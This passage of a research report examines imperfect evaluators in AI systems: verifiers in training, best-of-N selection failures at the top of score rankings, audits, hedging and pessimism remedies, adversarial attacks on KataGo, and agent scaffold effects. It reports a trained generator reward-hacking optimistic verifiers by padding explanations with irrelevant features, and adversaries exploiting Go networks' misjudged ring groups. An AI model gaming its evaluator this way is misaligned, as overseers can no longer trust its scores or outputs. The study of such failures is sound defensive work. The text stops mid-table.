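They also tested the verifiers without a generator, on a *probe grid* of prepared explanations. Some explanations named exactly the right features, while others omitted some of them, listed every feature or gave the wrong decision. The *selection error* is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting half. A verifier is *optimistic* if it scores explanations too high on average and *pessimistic* if it scores them too low.

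| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average gap from exact score | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
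| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The model scored 0.731 before training, and two figures in the last column mean two runs.

With the first two optimistic verifiers, the generator learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a perfect score from the verifier but 0.55 from the exact program. The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. It gave nearly every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps changed nothing. This is the extreme case of Razin's argument, where reward variance is zero.

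The last two verifiers' scores were at the wrong level but mostly ranked the answers correctly, and the generator did about as well as it did with the exact score. Training can therefore tolerate scores that are too low overall, because it compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question.

Arunkumar and colleagues report that optimistic errors did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for a given amount of selection error. That figure also adjusts for how many training steps changed the generator, and without this adjustment the difference nearly disappears in the table. Among verifiers with a selection error of about 0.2, the optimistic ones led to results 0.18 to 0.23 points below exact training, and the one that misread features led to results 0.19 to 0.22 points below. The verifier that misread features did less damage per step but changed the generator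 at every step.

A developer would also have noticed one kind of fault much more easily than the other. In one run, the optimistic verifier that accepted any sufficient features gave the trained model 0.94 on new cases, while the model's exact score had fallen to 0.67. The verifier that misread features gave scores of about 0.5 and 0.35 in its two runs, which were low enough that a developer would have looked for a problem.

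A replication used different software and a second model. The verifier that accepted any sufficient features did some damage in all ten new runs, and clear damage in seven, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Several possible explanations were tested, and none explained the smaller loss. Training was limited to models of at most 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the available hardware. Larger models may be a concern because, in one case, a better-trained starting model exploited a verifier that a weaker one had not. However, another stronger starting model did no more damage than before.

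### When ranking is enough

A system that only ranks doesn't need any of this calibration work if it draws a fixed number of answers, compares their final scores and returns the highest, and nobody uses the score for anything else. Park and colleagues agree in the case of best-of-N.

Even then, the evaluator has to be good at ranking answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. As with Iyengar's pooled figures, much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts.

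The reply also applies to some systems with a threshold. If a team uses labeled answers to find the lowest threshold that keeps errors below 5%, applying the same increasing function to every score moves the threshold, but the gate accepts the same answers. With the scores between 0.9 and 1, the threshold would be very close to 1. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a rule of this kind, which returns the first answer that scores above the threshold, at a range of thresholds. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the rule averaged about two draws and did better than an adaptive majority vote with any budget.

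Such a gate needs the right order across problems as well as within them. If an evaluator adds 0.2 to the score of every geometry answer, best-of-N still picks the same answers, but the gate will let through bad geometry answers. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found large differences between domains when they used language models to reject failed attempts by agents. With a 10% limit on errors, one leading model could reject 70% of attempts at live-web tasks without human review, but none in tool-use dialogues. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function could not have changed that, because the procedure uses only their ranks.

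Some uses require only one score to be reliable. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a system repairs an agent's tool-using code until an evaluator gives it 10 out of 10. When Gemma-4-26B was the evaluator, its scores were poorly calibrated overall, but 87% of the candidates it scored 10 were ready to run. It ranked independent samples less well than repaired drafts, so a team could not assume that a score of 10 would be equally reliable in best-of-N.

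Setting a threshold from data also takes more labels than one might expect. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates how many are needed to be 90% confident that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, when choosing among twenty possible thresholds. At least 51 labeled answers must fall above the threshold if all are correct, and more if any are wrong.

Those labels may not stay valid if the team adds best-of-N in front of the gate. In three of the four cases where Balaji's procedure set a threshold, the error rate among accepted answers was 12% to 52% above its target when the system chose the best of 32 answers. The generator and evaluator had not changed, but picking the highest of 32 scores favours answers that the evaluator overrates. The team would have to set the threshold again using answers selected by best-of-N.

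## Do results with few samples predict results with many?

A developer who has tested best-of-16 and wants to move to best-of-1,000 faces a larger version of the problem Balaji found with thresholds. The new system will mostly return answers with scores that few answers in the test reached.

### A fault in the top 1% of scores

Imagine ranking all the answers a generator might give to a prompt by their scores, and giving each one a position u between 0 and 1. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. Let Q(u) be the share of answers at position u that are right, averaged over prompts. *Whether or Where?* derives the accuracy of best-of-N from this curve, assuming that no two scores are equal:

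1. A random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it lands below u is simply u.
2. The best of N answers lands below u only if all N do, which has a chance of u^N.
3. The derivative of u^N is N u^(N−1), which is therefore the probability density of the winner's position. Averaging Q(u) with these weights gives the accuracy:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

With one sample, every position has the same weight. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking.

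Suppose answers in the top 1% of scores would normally be right 80% of the time, but a defect in the evaluator fills this band with wrong answers. The chance that the highest-scoring of N samples falls in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^N, so the defect lowers accuracy by 0.8 × (1 − 0.99^N).

| Samples | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Accuracy lost to the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8 points |
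| 4 | 4% | 3 points |
| 16 | 15% | 12 points |
| 64 | 47% | 38 points |
| 256 | 92% | 74 points |

Now suppose that, apart from the defect, correctness rises in a straight line from 0% for the lowest scores to 80% for the highest. A developer who tested budgets of up to eight samples would see accuracy rise from 39% to 65%, and might well decide to use more. But accuracy peaks at nine or ten samples, then falls to 41% at 64 and 6% at 256. The defect would be hard to detect from ranking accuracy, which it lowers only from 0.78 to 0.76.

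A fault confined to the highest-scoring fraction δ of answers changes the accuracy of best-of-N by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is never more than N × δ. If the fault affects one answer in a million, it lowers the accuracy of best-of-16 by at most 0.0016 percentage points. With a million samples, it could lower accuracy by 63 points.

A stored pool of 256 answers per prompt can be used to calculate accuracy at every budget up to 256 without generating more answers. Accuracy could still decline at larger budgets, even if it has risen smoothly so far. An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best, so its value depends on the top of the ranking, where the pool has few answers.

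### Evaluators that start alike and end differently

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reached a similar conclusion using the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a classifier. The curve plots the share of right answers the evaluator accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as its threshold is loosened from accepting nothing to accepting everything. The area under the curve is the AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy introduced earlier.

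For a single problem that the generator solves with probability π, the AUROC fully determines what a second sample is worth:

accuracy of best-of-2 − accuracy of one sample = π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1)

With more samples, the shape of the curve also matters. In the limit of many samples, only its slope s at the strictest end counts:

accuracy in the limit = sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

The slope is how many times more likely a right answer is to pass an extremely strict threshold than a wrong one. If the generator is right 20% of the time, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 71% and a slope of 40 gives 91%. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%. As its threshold gets stricter, rejection sampling approaches the same limit.

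An invented example shows how much the area can leave out. The generator is right half the time, and three evaluators score its answers:

- Evaluator D gives a high score to 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.
- Evaluator E gives a high score to half of the right answers and no wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.
- Evaluator F gives its very highest score to one wrong answer in sixteen, the next highest to 60% of right answers, and a low score to the rest.

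All three have an AUROC of 0.75. Ties are broken at random.

| Samples | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 78.9% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 74.8% | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| 16 | 75.0% | 99.3% | 60.1% |
| 64 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |

F is slightly ahead of D at four samples, and the two look the same at eight. After that, D stays at 75% while F keeps falling towards zero.

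Dorner and colleagues proved that early results can mislead this badly no matter how many samples they cover. For any evaluator whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples n, there are two other evaluators whose results match the first one's as closely as you like up to n samples. With more samples, one eventually reaches 100% accuracy and the other falls to zero. The bound from the quantile formula makes this easy to see. You can build both evaluators by changing the scores of so small a share of answers that n samples almost never include one, and filling the very top of the ranking with right answers for one evaluator and wrong answers for the other.

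If a higher score always means a better chance of being right, as it does for D and E, more samples never lower accuracy. But the developer still can't tell from early results whether accuracy is about to level off or will keep rising to 100%.

Dorner and colleagues tested this with real evaluators. They had Qwen3-1.7B write 1,000 answers to one GSM8K question and had language models grade each answer from 0 to 10, averaging five grades per answer. With two of these verifiers, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical up to three samples and then diverged. Predictions from the ROC curves closely matched both results. The researchers chose this question because it illustrates the point well, but they saw the same pattern over the whole GSM8K test set. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at low budgets but differed noticeably at higher ones.

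They also found that rejection sampling beat best-of-N at the same average number of samples, although the advantage disappeared at larger budgets. Rejection sampling is less convenient to run because the developer controls the budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and can't easily draw the samples in parallel.

The theorem shows what could happen, but it doesn't show that real evaluators often behave like F. Extrapolation can work. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000. In that experiment, though, the errors of a small reward model apparently followed a regular pattern all the way up the ranking. A developer can't know in advance whether an evaluator's errors will do the same.

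### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) showed in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that a fault can appear at the top of the ranking just because the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, without any special kind of bad answer.

Best-of-N succeeds on a problem if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly

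mean + standard deviation × √(2 log n)

With few samples, the higher mean usually wins. As n grows, the second term becomes more important, and the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins even if its mean is lower. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

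The table shows this calculation for two invented cases and two real reward models. The figures for the real models are Yano and colleagues' averages and variances for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems, so the crossovers are only a rough guide to what happens on any one problem.

| Case | Mean, right − wrong | Standard deviation, right | Standard deviation, wrong | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
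| Invented | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Invented | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2,981 |
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | about 22 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.30 | about 280 |

In the invented cases, halving the gap between the standard deviations moves the crossover from 7 samples to almost 3,000. A developer would therefore need very accurate estimates of the standard deviations to predict the crossover. The formula also leaves out how often the generator is right. If right answers are rare, a wrong one is more likely to get the top score, so the crossover comes sooner.

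Yano and colleagues scored a public dataset containing 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The risky pattern, in which right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, held in 71% of cases. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples for all four reward models whose full results they tabulate. With the Skywork model in the table above, accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192.

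So the pattern is common, but the harm often comes too late to matter or affects too few problems to outweigh the gains on others. On the problems the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 16% to 4%. Even that figure needs some care, because when 8,192 answers are drawn from a pool of 10,000, the pool's top-scoring answer is selected more than half the time. The result for each problem therefore depends heavily on whether that one answer is right.

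Assuming normal distributions is also relatively optimistic. More samples keep helping when a score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. *Whether or Where?* analyzes other independent errors. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, accuracy levels off below the maximum. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-N eventually does no better than picking an answer at random. In simulations with such heavy-tailed errors, a better evaluator delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. When the correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the best number of samples rose only from 12 to 32.

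Results can even fall below those of random choice if the evaluator's errors are largest for the worst answers. Yano and colleagues describe the same mechanism. In one simulated case of this kind, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### How often do more samples hurt?

*Whether or Where?* runs its broadest check on public data collected for another purpose. Four generators, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had each answered prompts from five benchmarks, with 32 answers per prompt. Thirteen learned reward models had scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark.

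In 59 of the 65 cases, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of programming exercises. In one, Eurus-RM-7B's accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, accuracy fell with every additional sample, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a single answer. One of those three was Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the test.

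The overrated programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, include a description of the function and come with an explanation. The failures also depended on which model wrote the code. Programs in Eurus-RM-7B's top eighth were 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did.

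An ordinary test of pairwise ranking accuracy would have caught these failures, because the six reward models ranked between 39% and 54% of MBPP+ pairs correctly. None was much better than chance, and some were clearly worse. The data include no reward model that ranks well overall and fails only at the top. With at most 32 answers per prompt, they could hardly have revealed one that fails only in the top 1%.

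A larger pool did turn up one failure, in an artificial setting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, and four reward models scored them both with the question and without it. A reward model based on Tulu 3 8B gave these results:

| What the reward model received | Ranking accuracy | Best budget | Loss from there to 256 samples | Top 1% of answers compared with average |
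|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | 64 | 0.5 points (may be chance) | +5.4 points |
| Answer only | 0.58 | 4 | 6.0 points | −3.1 points |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 0.70 | 96 | 0.8 points (may be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | 16 | 1.0 points (may be chance) | +2.3 points |

Accuracy probably declined in the answer-only test because of the unfamiliar format, which put the answer where the user's message normally goes. The missing question is a less likely cause, because the test in the third row also left it out and accuracy didn't clearly decline. That test kept the usual format of a question followed by a reply. A mistake in the code that passes answers to a reward model could produce the same fault in a real system.

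Another reward model, based on Qwen3-4B, still gave its best results at 256 samples when it saw the answer without the question. Across all sixteen combinations of reward model, benchmark (MATH-500 or GSM8K) and format (with or without the question), the Tulu case was the only decline too large to attribute to chance.

### Auditing the top scores

A developer with labeled answers can look for this kind of fault directly. The audit in *Whether or Where?* works like this for a pool of 32 answers per prompt:

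1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. In one half, find the share of right answers among the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt, and subtract the share among all 32. Average the difference over prompts.
3. If the result is negative, find the budget that gives the highest accuracy on this half and use it as a cap. Otherwise, keep all 32 samples.
4. Measure what the cap gains or loses on the other half.

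The split matters because the best budget on one set of prompts will look good there partly by luck.

The cap beat best-of-32 by an average of 9.2 points across the six failing combinations, measured on prompts not used to choose it. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, since most needed no cap. The audit predicted where a cap would help with an AUROC of 0.98, but low ranking accuracy predicted it almost as well, at 0.97, and the difference could easily be chance. One of the nine cases where a cap clearly helped came from GPQA, the set of hard science questions, so the benefit wasn't quite limited to code.

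The audit's main burden is labeling, because it needs true verdicts on many answers per prompt. The pool must be large enough to include answers that expose the fault. With 32 answers per prompt, the top eighth is four answers, but checking the top 1% takes at least 100 answers per prompt. If an evaluator passes, the result applies only to selection from pools no larger than the one tested.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to cap the number of samples without labels. While the system is sampling, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. If the other distribution is wider, the system calculates n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples. It always draws at least 32, because the formula is unreliable for small numbers.

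This saved 21% to 32% of the samples at the largest budget and left overall accuracy nearly unchanged. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for three of the four reward models in the full results and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth, so the rule's main benefit is that it needs fewer samples. The rule can backfire when wrong answers have the higher mean, because it then mixes up the two groups. Wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases, but this could make the system stop too early in only 1.4%.

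### Hedging

A developer can also keep the samples and select less aggressively. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They call their remedy hedging. One form of it, soft best-of-N, draws N answers and picks one at random with a probability proportional to

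exp(λ × score)

If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 1 and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the three answers have chances of 9%, 24% and 67%.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of samples. Its only setting is the average number of samples, and when the scores are spread evenly it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the generator's usual answers. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting for any of these methods from a set of answers with both evaluator scores and true scores, so hedging needs the same kind of labels as the audit.

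HedgeTune depends on a theorem in which Khalaf and colleagues claim that, whatever the true reward, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. The quantile formula shows that this is too strong. If we modify the earlier evaluator with the faulty top 1% so that the top one answer in a million is always right, accuracy peaks at nine or ten samples, is close to zero at 1,000 and is above 60% at a million, so it changes direction twice. *Whether or Where?* proves instead that accuracy can't change direction more often than Q(u) does. So if correctness rises with the score and then falls without rising again, a developer can safely stop at the first budget where another sample doesn't help.

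In the public pools, a rank-based form of soft best-of-N gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 in the six failing combinations, the same gain as the cap. This is expected because, with ranks between 0 and 1 and λ = 8, the method picks from the top 1% about 8% of the time however many samples it has, which is about as often as best-of-8 does. The cap gives the same protection and needs 24 fewer samples.

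### Pessimism

Caps and hedging treat all high-scoring answers alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to single out the suspicious ones. They assume that a reward model is reliable on the kind of answer the generator usually writes and less reliable on unusual ones, so they lower the score of unusual answers:

adjusted score = score − λ × unusualness

The method trains a small network on ordinary, unlabeled answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for similar answers and badly for others, so the size of its error measures how unusual an answer is.

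They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and up to 512 samples. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Each cell shows the highest accuracy across all sample counts, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
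| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. Both figures are relative, and the larger one compares the new method's best accuracy with the reward model's worst. At 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

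On the other two benchmarks, the combined score still declined, and the system did better without the reward model. No penalty can fully correct for the harm the reward model does on these problems while it still determines part of the score.

Two of their examples suggest that some of the improvement may come from the penalty favouring answers in the required format, which a simple rule could also do. In one, the problem asks for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do, and the right answer is 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the top rank to a long one that mixed up two of the people and arrived at 50. The adjusted score moved it to 996th place, but that answer had also ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special marker. In the other example, a short, correct answer that followed the instruction rose from 976th to first.

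The penalty adds two more network passes for each answer, which Yu and colleagues estimate takes about the same order of computation as scoring the answer. The penalty also has to be fairly strong. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight in the combined score, compared with 80.2% at 60% and 81.0% at 80%. The choice of network made a smaller difference. More powerful networks did slightly worse, and Yu and colleagues think this is because those networks also learn to predict the representations of unusual answers.

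### Does best-of-N need replacing?

Earlier theoretical work found best-of-N suboptimal, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this result came from how the work measured success. That work judged best-of-N by the average true reward of the chosen answers and assumed that the reward model's scores were numerically close to the true ones. Doubling every score would break that assumption but wouldn't change which answers best-of-N selects.

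They use the win rate instead, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the same generator, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two typical answers is better. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N with the right N is optimal in both the win rate it achieves and the number of samples it needs. The more complicated method that the earlier work recommended can have a much lower win rate.

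The guarantee depends on choosing the right N. Best-of-N can still get worse at larger N, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalizes answers the generator is unlikely to write. With a suitable penalty, the variant's guaranteed win rate is as good and doesn't fall as N grows.

A developer can't determine the best N from a reward model's small average error. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1% of scores, so the model could misjudge all of those answers and still have an error of about 2%. Best-of-4 would return one of them 4% of the time, and best-of-256 would return one 92% of the time. To find the N above which more samples do harm, a developer needs answers of known quality from that top 1%.

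## What happens when the search or the scaffold is cut back

Cutting back the search should make a system worse if search has been making up for a weak evaluator, and better if search has been finding candidates that the evaluator overrates.

Go gives the cleanest results because researchers can change how many positions a program examines per move without changing its networks, and the rules determine who won.

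### How search corrects KataGo's networks

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy head*, which acts as the generator, gives a probability for each possible next move. The *value head*, which is the evaluator, estimates the probability of winning from the current board. Both learn from games that KataGo plays against itself. The policy head learns to favour the moves that tree search preferred, and the value head learns to predict the actual results.

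KataGo normally runs Monte Carlo tree search, which can correct errors from both its policy and value heads. It can also play from the policy head alone, without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is then about as strong as a top-100 European player.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the search has reached a position where the opponent is to move and could capture a large group of KataGo's stones, but neither head's output reflects the danger. The opponent also has five ordinary moves. The policy head gives each of these a probability of about 20%, and the value head gives the opponent a 1% chance of winning after any of them. The policy head gives the capture a probability of only 0.1%. Using the formula from the start of the report, with c = 1 and untried moves counted as worth zero, the search first tries the capture after about 1,400 visits to this position. Once the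 stones are off the board, the value head rates the opponent as winning, and nearly all later visits go to the capture.

But KataGo may need many more visits in total to give that position 1,400. If the position is two moves ahead and receives one visit in 25, KataGo needs about 34,000 visits to find the capture. Until then, averaging the values of positions in that part of the tree doesn't help, because they all contain the same overrated group.

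### An opponent trained to find the fault

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary much as KataGo trains itself, with two main changes. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not directly use its weights. They started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

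The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then restricted when KataGo may pass, which prevented these losses and left its general strength about the same, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary exploits a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

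| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule makes little difference here, since the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without it. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between them could be chance, but the decline from 4,096 visits is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

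The adversary itself plays badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's defeats therefore came from a specific weakness and not from a stronger opponent.

In a typical lost game, KataGo predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. That confidence often collapsed just one move before the capture. This fits the invented example, because the search corrects the estimate only when it reaches the capture, too late for KataGo to save the group. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

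Without search, KataGo plays from the policy head and never uses the value head, so the adversary's 100% win rate measures a fault in the generator, not the evaluator. Going from no search to 4,096 visits adds the evaluator and the search together, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The fall in the adversary's win rate between 4,096 and 10 million visits is better evidence that search compensates for bad evaluations, because KataGo uses both heads throughout that range.

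More search helped KataGo here, unlike in the games with lookahead pathology or in best-of-N with an evaluator that overrates bad answers. The opponent, not KataGo's own search, steered the game into the overrated positions, and KataGo then had a chance to find the way out by searching.

### Why normal play did not reveal it

Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A developer who judged KataGo by its results against strong opponents would have had no reason to suspect the weakness, because the attack consists largely of bad moves that strong opponents avoid.

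A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The same method beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

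Cutting KataGo's search in ordinary games would not have exposed the fault either. KataGo would have played worse, but so would any program with less time to look ahead, and the weaker play would not have shown that ring-shaped groups were the problem. Varying the search budget was informative only once researchers had positions that the evaluator badly misjudged.

### New defences, new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new network using just 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as its original training. Against a network trained on the attack positions, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

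*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
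|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries, so they don't measure the effect of search alone. The transformer also lost to attacks on ring-shaped groups, which rules out the convolutional architecture as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays against a copy of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither side would choose.

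Another adversary exploited a different weakness. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing, in a situation where the rule against repeating a position stopped the network from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it was less effective at high visit counts than the attacks on rings. In general, the adversaries won less often as KataGo searched more, though some adversaries' win rates fell much faster than others'.

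The defended networks were good at beating the attacks they had trained against. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the new attacks look to people like only slight variations on the old one. KataGo evidently learned to handle particular examples of the weakness without learning the general principle that a ring of stones can die.

### Scaffold changes with large effects

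Researchers usually swap a language-model agent's whole scaffold for another and compare the scores, because the agent has no single setting like KataGo's visit count.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs models under more than one scaffold, and some scores differ greatly between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small version of the software-repair benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent but 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. With the same change, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

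The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so a 34-point difference is 17 tasks. That is far too many to attribute to chance, but the comparison is between a scaffold built for repairing software and a general-purpose one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each one twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, under three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one managed the model's context better, simplified its tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one added several kinds of checking and recovery.

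| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the choice of model moved it by 2.5 to 5 points under any one scaffold. The paper reports that the variance due to the scaffold was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. But Zhang and colleagues picked models close together and scaffolds deliberately far apart, so a high ratio was likely. They also count six cases in which two models swap rank between two scaffolds. Three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

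Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made a comparison across five models. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each, and three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
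- A planner-executor, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh context.
- A planner-actor-rater, in which the model also reviews its progress and decides whether the work is finished or needs revision.

The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault arose when the model fetched web pages, and it mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. If the excluded attempts were on harder questions than the rest, leaving them out would make the structured scaffolds look too good, so the real gap may be between 14 and 28 points.

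Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, with the faulty attempts left out, this was true within the Claude family. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold.

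### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The 99.9% that OpenAI announced in September 2026 came from the provider adapter.

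| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
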